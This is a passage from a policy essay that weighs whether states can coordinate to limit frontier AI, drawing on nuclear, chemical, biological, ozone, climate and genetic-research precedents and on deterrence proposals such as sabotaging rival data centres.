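Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can restrain one another without an agreement. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and covert interference, then with open cyberattacks, and finally by bombing its data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

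The main attraction of deterrence is that it requires no trust. But a state would still have to know when its rival was getting close to a decisive advantage (Arnold, 2025, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*). Suppose one in 20 rival projects is truly close, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 90% of those and 10% of the rest. About two thirds of the alarms would then be false, so a state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack projects that were not close.

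In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack. Under the sabotage proposal, a state has to strike first, based on its judgement of a research programme, and its target may have nuclear weapons. If the developer keeps copies of its model elsewhere, an attack may only delay the programme. States that expect attacks also have a reason to hide or bury their data centres, which would make a later treaty harder to check.

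Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would build the threat into an agreement, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power its rival had added since the deal. It could use a kill switch, or the rival's new data centres could be in a third country, so that destroying them would not mean attacking the rival's territory. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

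This reduces the reward for using an agreement to build up strength and then leaving. But a government could also press the switch without cause or threaten to do so to win an unrelated dispute, and a hacker might gain control of it. The host countries would also have to agree to become targets.

### Wider talks

An agreement between two countries, or among democracies, would leave others free to develop dangerous systems. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to Amodei's approach for this reason and argues that a system excluding much of the world will struggle with verification and legitimacy. These are good reasons to let other countries join, but probably not to wait for all of them, since most have no frontier developer.

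Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would start with the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it cannot enforce its members' agreements. The published outline includes no limit on the pace of development.

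Talks on autonomous weapons show how slow a broad forum can be. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons. The Science Diplomat (2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

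The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to check, because a software update can turn a drone that needs a person's approval to fire into one that does not, without changing anything an inspector could see from outside.

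## Evidence from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

The fourth premise of the coordination argument is that the history of other technologies gives no assurance that institutions will act in time. Weapons are the closest precedent for an AI agreement between great powers, because a government that gives up a weapon has to worry that its rival has secretly kept one.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and many of the scientists who had built them expected an arms race. A State Department committee thought inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and every plant that could help make a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes what became of the proposal.

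President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no country could veto that punishment. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs last. The Soviet Union proposed destroying all bombs first, within three months, and letting each country punish its own violators. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

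Any order of inspection and disarmament would have favored one side. Baruch's plan would have let the United States learn where Soviet mines and plants were, then withdraw and keep its bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could confirm that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined". After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors. Many American officials believed their monopoly would last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart in 1948, a year before the first Soviet test. The two countries' combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

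The Baruch Plan is not a clear case of coordination failure, because Stalin would probably have refused joint restraint even with firm assurances, and by mid-1946 Washington was negotiating mainly for propaganda. American overconfidence also contributed to the plan's failure, which is a warning to any government that counts on a lasting lead in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American side.

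### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most countries would rather live in a region without nuclear weapons than join a local arms race, but a country that expects its neighbour to build a bomb may want one too. This is an assurance game. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear industries. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had already tested a bomb promised to pursue disarmament.

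Inspectors compare a country's records of uranium and plutonium with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect any removal of material. Countries can accept this partly because nuclear plants are few and separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors learn little about other industries or the armed forces.

President Kennedy said in March 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard 2012, *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Today there are nine. Kennedy's defence secretary had given him a secret list of eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973. Three of them (China, India and Israel) have it now. A fourth, South Africa, built a few bombs and dismantled them. The other four (Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany) never built any.

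The treaty cannot explain the whole gap, because the forecasts were probably too high. As a candidate in 1960, Kennedy warned of "10, 15, or 20" nuclear nations by the end of 1964, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). By then there were five, even though the NPT did not yet exist. American intelligence agencies had been less alarmed. In the 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61*, they thought it unlikely that any non-communist country, apart from a few such as India, would start a weapons programme in the next several years.

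Alliances, pressure and competing military spending also limited the number of nuclear-armed states. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret weapons work. Sweden gave up its programme partly because a bomb would have taken money from its other forces. The Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on a bargain between the superpowers about how far NATO could share nuclear weapons, which CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) dates to 1964–66.

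Statistical studies have not separated these causes. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that thirteen quantitative studies of the treaty's effect reached differing results. Countries that did not want a bomb had the least to lose by signing, so a low rate of proliferation among members is weak evidence that the treaty prevented it.

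The inspection record is more direct evidence. No country had built a bomb while under the treaty's safeguards, and only North Korea had withdrawn, according to a 2021 CSIS article, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty probably made pressure more effective, since it gave other governments early evidence of cheating and a rule to cite. But NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists responding to violations and detecting them in time as separate requirements. The IAEA found in 1992 that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the samples, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

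### Limits on American and Russian arsenals

The United States and the Soviet Union could both have saved money by building fewer weapons, but each feared that the other would cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they did not allow enough inspections to rule this out because inspections also reveal where a country is weak and what to attack. If a country has to reveal too much to prove that it is complying, no deal is possible.

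Their model shows how much detection a deal needs. Suppose a country that arms in secret pays *k* in each period and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* more to it than being caught and punished, but also exposes the cheating. If it has not yet succeeded, its rival detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out discounting, the country complies when

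[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the expected loss of the reward, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. With made-up values of 0.1 for *λ*, 2 for *k*, 20 for *S* and 80 for *G*, the rival must detect at least 22% of attempts. If *G* doubles to 160, it must detect at least 67%. Checks must therefore be much better for a weapon that could give a decisive advantage.

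Satellites increase *τ* without requiring a country to admit inspectors. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when the United States wanted inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT in 1972. Missiles had also become easier to distinguish from space rockets because both countries now kept many of their missiles in underground silos.

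Satellites could not reliably track the smaller mobile missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union banned in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without learning the design of permitted ones.

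The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at its peak in 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026. Treaties explain only part of the fall. The Cold War also ended, and in 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through separate announcements, with no inspections. In a later book, Vaynman argues that new leaders and domestic upheaval can make such agreements possible.

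Treaties also shifted competition to whatever they left out. The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. The proposed cap on new data centre power would leave a similar gap.

### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data. Russia suspended its part in these checks in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026. For the first time in decades, the only limit on both arsenals was a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss in *(Just Like) New START is Over*.

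The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Russian state media reported in November that Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026), but that agreement does not limit weapons.

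China is reluctant to join because its arsenal is much smaller, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains. Kristensen and Korda put China's arsenal at about 620 warheads and Russia's usable stockpile at about 4,400. A freeze would keep China far behind, while equal limits would require Russia and the United States to either make very deep cuts or let China catch up. An AI agreement that froze the current ranking would give China the same reason to refuse.

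It is too early to measure how the treaty's end has affected arsenals. The estimated number of usable warheads worldwide had already grown by about 130 during 2025, partly because estimates were revised. But Kristensen and Korda immediately lost the official figures that the treaty had required the two countries to exchange.

### Two conventions, one with inspectors

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons both ban an entire class of weapons, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

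| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| Took effect | 1975 | 1997 |
| How states check compliance | Consultations and complaints to the UN Security Council | Declarations, and inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| Main result | A legal ban, with no system to confirm it | Destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023 |
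| Worst known violation | A secret Soviet programme that employed tens of thousands of people | Repeated attacks by Syria's government |

A state that cheats on either treaty hopes to have a weapon its enemies have given up. The Soviet Union helped write the biological convention and then expanded its programme under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

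The chemical convention has worked much better for weapons that states declared than for weapons they hid. Inspectors watched states destroy their declared weapons, and they also visit chemical plants that could make more. In September 2017 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russia. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had carried out chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. In February 2026 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was still calling for support to help Syria's new government destroy leftover weapons.

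Inspection therefore explains why other countries can be confident that the declared stockpiles are gone. It explains less of the difference in cheating, for two reasons. The chemical convention came after the Cold War, when Russia and the United States had less reason to cheat and more reason to save money. Biological weapons are also harder to check. A chemical arsenal meant for a battlefield weighs thousands of tonnes, whereas a laboratory can keep a small sample of a microbe and grow more within days, using the same equipment as a vaccine maker. This difficulty partly explains the lack of inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would risk exposing military and commercial secrets.

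Inspectors can uncover biological weapons if they have enough access. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals needed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme. But Iraq had accepted these inspections after losing a war. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein later obstructed inspectors because American intelligence was using the inspections to help his opponents overthrow him. His resistance made the United States think he was still hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

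### Which came first, detection or agreement?

Technical work and diplomacy helped advance each other in the history of nuclear test bans. In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. According to CNA, doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing had hampered the talks.

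Small underground explosions were the hardest to detect, because their seismic waves can look like those of earthquakes. During the talks it became clear how little seismologists knew about this, so in 1959 the United States started a research programme called Vela, which paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs. According to *Letter from Fisk to McCloy*, an expert panel estimated in March 1961 a 60 to 90% chance of detecting underground explosions of one to two kilotons in the Soviet Union and China. The estimate assumed that Vela would deliver the expected results within three years.

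If each test had an independent 60% chance of being detected, a single explosion would escape detection 40% of the time, but three would all escape only about 6% of the time. That risk of detection might deter a long series of tests. But the US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a full ban without adequate on-site checks, according to their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). Better seismographs would have answered that objection, but not the Joint Chiefs' argument, in another memorandum, that only energetic testing could keep the United States ahead.

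The treaty that the three countries signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, though the superpowers kept testing underground for decades. The available detection methods therefore shaped what the countries could agree on.

Seismology has since largely solved the detection problem. A global monitoring network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than one kiloton. Yet the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not taken effect, because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Governments paid for the research because they wanted a test ban, and the research made wider agreements possible, but it could not make governments want those agreements.

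### How AI compares

A nuclear warhead has no commercial use, whereas AI companies sell the same models that worry governments. The chemical industry is a useful comparison because it is also huge and profitable. It accepted inspections after helping to design rules that protected its trade secrets. But most chemical companies had no interest in selling nerve agents, so the ban did not affect their main products, while a limit on the most capable AI models would affect the main products of AI companies.

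Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments ran nuclear research in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe expect companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. That is too pessimistic for frontier models, because governments can control the supply of chips and regulate the companies. But a government that signs an AI agreement would have to enforce it on businesses that have their own money and lobbyists, instead of closing its own laboratories.

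AI's key inputs, chips and data centres, are less visible than those of nuclear weapons but more visible than those of biological weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships because spies could easily count them, but did not limit air forces, partly because factories could convert civilian aircraft into bombers. A large data centre is as conspicuous as a battleship under construction, but its purpose is hard to judge, like that of an aircraft factory. If training becomes much more efficient, small facilities will be able to do dangerous AI work, as they can in biology.

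The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be the value of a lead. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, so rivals can settle for rough equality. According to an article in the security policy magazine War on the Rocks, there is no such basis for restraint in an AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly. In Coe and Vaynman's model, *G* would then be very large and detection would have to be nearly certain.

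The danger of AI is also harder to see. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, yet countries still failed to reach an agreement in 1946. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed people in the industry but caused no comparable destruction.

Weapons agreements have also been slow. Negotiators took almost five years to reach the 1963 test ban and more than a decade to write the chemical convention, and destroying the declared chemical weapons took another 30 years. Each of these took longer than the one to two years in Amodei's Davos forecast. Negotiators can move faster when they have tested methods to build on. New START took about a year, largely because negotiators could adapt inspection rules from an earlier treaty. AI has no such treaty yet, but governments could develop and test ways to check compliance before they agree on limits, as the United States did with seismographs.

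## Evidence from ozone, climate and genetic research

Refrigerants, fossil fuels and genetic research resemble AI more than most weapons do, because people sell them, use them or build careers on them. Governments and scientists have tried to limit all three, with very different results.

### Why large agreements are hard to sustain

Scott Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asked which treaties countries would join and keep when no court can force them to. Suppose there are ten countries, and each member of a treaty pays 1 to cut its pollution. Each cut gives every country, member or not, a benefit of 0.4.

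| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3 | (none left) |

Two members would lose by cooperating, so they would stop. A treaty with three members is stable because all three gain, and if one left, the other two would stop cooperating and its payoff would fall from 0.2 to 0. A fourth member gets 0.6 but would get 1.2 by leaving, because the other three would still gain by cooperating. They could threaten to stop if it left, but it has no reason to believe them because stopping would hurt them too.

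The treaty therefore has three members. Together the ten countries get 9, compared with 30 if they all cooperated. In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit, which is 1/0.4 = 2.5 here.

If the benefit is only 0.11 instead of 0.4, all ten countries join, but each gains just 0.1. Barrett concludes that a treaty can sustain full cooperation among many countries only when they have little to gain from it. A strong habit of keeping promises doesn't help much, because countries can choose not to make them.

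Governments can attract more members to an international agreement by requiring less of each. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, found that a coalition can start small and become large if its members cooperate only partially. Governments then choose between a deep agreement among a few countries and a shallow one among many. The Paris Agreement on climate change, under which almost every country sets its own target, is shallow.

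AI has a smaller participation problem, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, since neither can leave and expect the other to carry on alone. But the model assumes everyone can see who is cooperating. It also assumes the only gain from staying out is avoiding the cost of cooperating, whereas a country that breaks an AI agreement might win a lasting lead.

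The number of countries that matter could also grow during a slowdown. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an outsider that obtains enough chips to catch up with the members of an agreement. He recommends letting members leave on four months' notice, because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

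In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985, but it set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The first version of the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required them to stop almost completely.

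*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific consensus among the conditions for this success. That slightly overstates the consensus at the time, because scientists had not yet established what caused the hole when governments signed. The evidence was already strong enough to cause concern, and it became much stronger over the next few months.

Substitutes for CFCs mattered at least as much. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced its support for international limits in 1986. It could expect to sell replacement chemicals at higher prices, and a worldwide limit would stop foreign rivals from undercutting it with the old ones. The treaty has continued to serve producers' interests. According to Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts*, President Trump signed legislation on the treaty's latest amendment at the request of industry groups.

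The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In the example above, joining costs an outsider 1 and brings it 0.4 in extra benefit, so any trade penalty above 0.6 makes joining worthwhile. The threat was credible because members wanted the restrictions anyway, to stop CFC production from moving abroad.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and richer ones set up a fund to pay for the poorer countries' switch to other chemicals. In the example, a new member needs 0.6 in compensation, while its cuts are worth 3.6 to the other nine countries combined.

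Barrett doubts that the rich countries faced much of a dilemma. The benefits of banning CFCs were so large relative to the cost that each of them would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. The difficulty was bringing in poorer countries and keeping production from relocating. The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that payments and trade measures can widen an agreement, but weak evidence that great powers can escape a prisoner's dilemma.

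Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the substances banned under the Montreal Protocol, according to UNEP (2022), the UN's environment programme. Meteorological Technology International's *Ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years* reports that, if countries keep to current policies, ozone over the Antarctic should return to its 1980 level around 2066, which is almost 80 years after the protocol was signed.

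The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of success. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, and NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes its size to unusually strong winds circling the pole. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. Laura Revell, an atmospheric scientist, said in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery* (2025) that emissions at the rates of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the entire ozone layer by the middle of this century.

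CFCs are also unusually easy to monitor because they spread through the air. When emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell again. Other countries could not detect a secret AI training run by sampling the air.

Some of the first substitutes still damage ozone, and others are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty's members are now phasing out the former and cutting back the latter, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

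### Why Kyoto did not repeat it

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. It set no emission limits for developing countries, including China and India. The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew.

The countries that stayed in met their targets, though some did it by buying credits from others. Several former communist countries met theirs easily because their industries had collapsed. Meanwhile, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. This fits Barrett's view that getting countries to join is harder than getting members to comply.

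By 1995 the UN's climate panel had concluded that humans were probably affecting the climate, so scientific evidence was not lacking. But because coal and oil had no cheap substitutes, producers fought the limits instead of profiting from them. Rich countries could pay for clean projects in poorer ones, but the poorer countries did not have to accept a limit in return.

Kyoto also had no trade measures against countries outside the treaty, which Barrett considers the crucial difference from Montreal. A country that missed its target faced a deeper cut in the next period, but it could avoid that by leaving. But trade measures alone might not have been enough. Almost every product takes energy to make, so restrictions harsh enough to change a large country's energy policy would also have hurt the countries imposing them.

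Solar and wind power have since become much cheaper, and countries now build them partly for their own benefit. Safety methods with a low alignment tax could do something similar for AI.

An AI agreement could copy some of the Montreal Protocol's incentives. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests sharing AI resources and technology with countries behind the frontier to encourage them to sign. Members could also sell advanced chips only to other members, which would reward countries that join and penalize those that don't. These incentives would work best on countries that have neither frontier models nor their own chips. China has frontier models and is developing its own chips, so it would be harder to persuade.

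### A pause by scientists

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have put DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria.

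As far as anyone knows, the pause held until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work but keep the most dangerous experiments on hold. Experiments with a higher estimated risk required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research in 1974, many of the scientists knew one another, and most depended on public money. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar recommendations into rules for the research it funded, so a university that broke them could lose its grants. The rules did not bind private companies, but many followed them.

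Competition still put researchers under pressure to break the rules. In 1977 the journal Science reported that a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene had used a carrier for the DNA before the NIH had certified it.

The feared accidents did not happen, and experiments suggested that the risks were lower than scientists had thought. The NIH began to loosen its rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. People who doubt the dangers of AI can reasonably cite this as a false alarm. But the pause itself lasted only about seven months, which was a small sacrifice for learning how serious the risks were.

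Recombinant DNA research is also a useful precedent for ending a limit. Finke examined major treaties on weapons, climate and ozone and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. A ban on CFCs can be permanent because other chemicals cool refrigerators just as well. But a permanent limit on AI would give up large benefits, so governments will want to know when any limit would end. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when AI development can safely continue.

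The NIH's method of enforcement would not work on frontier AI companies, because they pay for their own research. Scientists may also have less influence now that thousands of researchers have built careers on AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suggests in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that scientific communities have the most power over a technology when it is new.

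### Gene-edited babies

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so any resulting children can pass the changes on. At an international summit in 2015, scientists declared that using it to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

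The declaration failed to stop one determined scientist, but the reaction to the resulting births probably discouraged others. More than 70 countries prohibit using germline-edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and nobody has publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo.

The prohibition on gene-edited babies has been a fairly easy test of restraint, because the older editing methods often caused unintended changes and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. The test is getting harder. Researchers have used a newer technique that may make it possible to engineer embryos, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics, a start-up in New York, hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing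 genes in embryos outweigh the risks. If the prohibition survives once editing is safe and profitable, it will be much better evidence that people can hold back.

A single violation also does less harm in genetics than it might in AI. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and the world had time to respond. AI Impacts points out that one powerful AI system might endanger everyone. In that case, even rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

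### The cases side by side

The historical cases in this table run roughly from the most successful to the least, followed by AI as it stood in December 2026.

| Case | Actors that mattered | Gain from defecting | Ease of checking | Substitutes | Payments or penalties | Visible shock first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A few producers, then nearly all states | Small | Easy, through air samples | Good | Both | Yes, the ozone hole |
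| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Few laboratories | Scientific priority | Moderate | Safer versions of the experiments | Loss of grants | No |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Nearly all states | Limited | Good for declared stocks | Other weapons | Inspections, trade limits on non-members | Yes, gas attacks in several wars |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Three states | Small | Easy above ground | Underground tests | None | Yes, fallout and the Cuban missile crisis |
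| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Dozens of states | Large for some | Moderate, with inspectors | Allies' protection | Both | Yes, Hiroshima and Cuba |
| US and Russian arsenal limits, from 1972 | Two states | Moderate | Good for silos, poor for mobile missiles | Weapons outside the limits | Threat of matching | Partly, Cuba ten years earlier |
| Germline editing, from 2015 | Many clinics and laboratories | Fame, perhaps profit | Hard before a birth | Embryo screening | Prison in some countries | No, but stricter laws followed the 2018 births |
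| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Dozens of states | Large | Good for fossil fuels | Expensive at the time | Weak | No single event |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Nearly all states | Uncertain | Very hard | Other weapons | Weak | No |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Two states | Very large | Hard | None | Threatened punishment | Yes, Hiroshima |
| AI, December 2026 | A few companies, mainly in two states | Possibly a lasting lead | Large sites are visible, their use is not | Weaker models, partly effective safety methods | None tied to a joint limit | Partly, the July break-in |

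The gain from defecting fits the pattern of successes and failures better than the number of actors or the presence of a visible shock. Where limits held well, the parties mostly gave up something they could replace or did not badly need. The Montreal Protocol now includes nearly every country, while the Baruch Plan failed with only two countries to reconcile. Biologists paused genetic research without an accident to prompt them, and the bombing of Hiroshima did not produce an agreement.

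By that measure, AI governance looks more like the Baruch Plan or Kyoto than Montreal. But AI has few important actors, and their chips come from even fewer suppliers, so penalties would be easier to create than they were for fossil fuels. No earlier technology matches AI on every criterion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a comparison with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering that reached the same conclusion.

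### Famous cases and abandoned inventions

Ten cases are too few to show which of six features caused the results, especially when several features occur together. The Montreal Protocol had good substitutes, payments, trade penalties and easy monitoring, so its success does not show whether three of the four would have been enough. The entries are also judgements by people who know how each case ended. For example, the gain from continuing to make CFCs looks small now partly because the substitutes worked.

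The list also favours famous cases. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that nobody built. He estimates that states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most. The United States never built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller envisaged, with 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Counting such cases makes restraint look more common.

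But many abandoned technologies may simply have been bad investments. Maas's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as dangerous, and the early electric car, which he thinks lost out partly because Americans saw petrol cars as more masculine. Poor batteries are a simpler explanation. If companies dropped these products because they were unprofitable, that is no evidence that they would give up a profitable technology.

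AI Impacts looked for harder tests and studied three in detail: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Each could have been worth billions of dollars a year or more. The group's biggest doubt is whether anyone in a position to act could have collected that money. For example, a faster Covid vaccine would have saved many lives, but its maker might not have earned much more. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

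These cases also show that restraint can be a mistake. If infecting volunteers would have brought vaccines a month earlier, caution led to thousands of deaths. Most of the restraint on nuclear power came from countries acting separately, so it is not evidence that they can coordinate.

Maas doubts that the causes of past restraint apply well to AI. States and companies found it easier to abandon projects that needed many years of work before producing anything useful, but AI companies can sell each new model along the way.

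### Does governance have to wait for a crisis?

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. The think tank Chatham House gives two more examples, nuclear safety rules after the Chernobyl accident and banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases, experts had long understood the risks, but governments acted only after a disaster made it hard not to.

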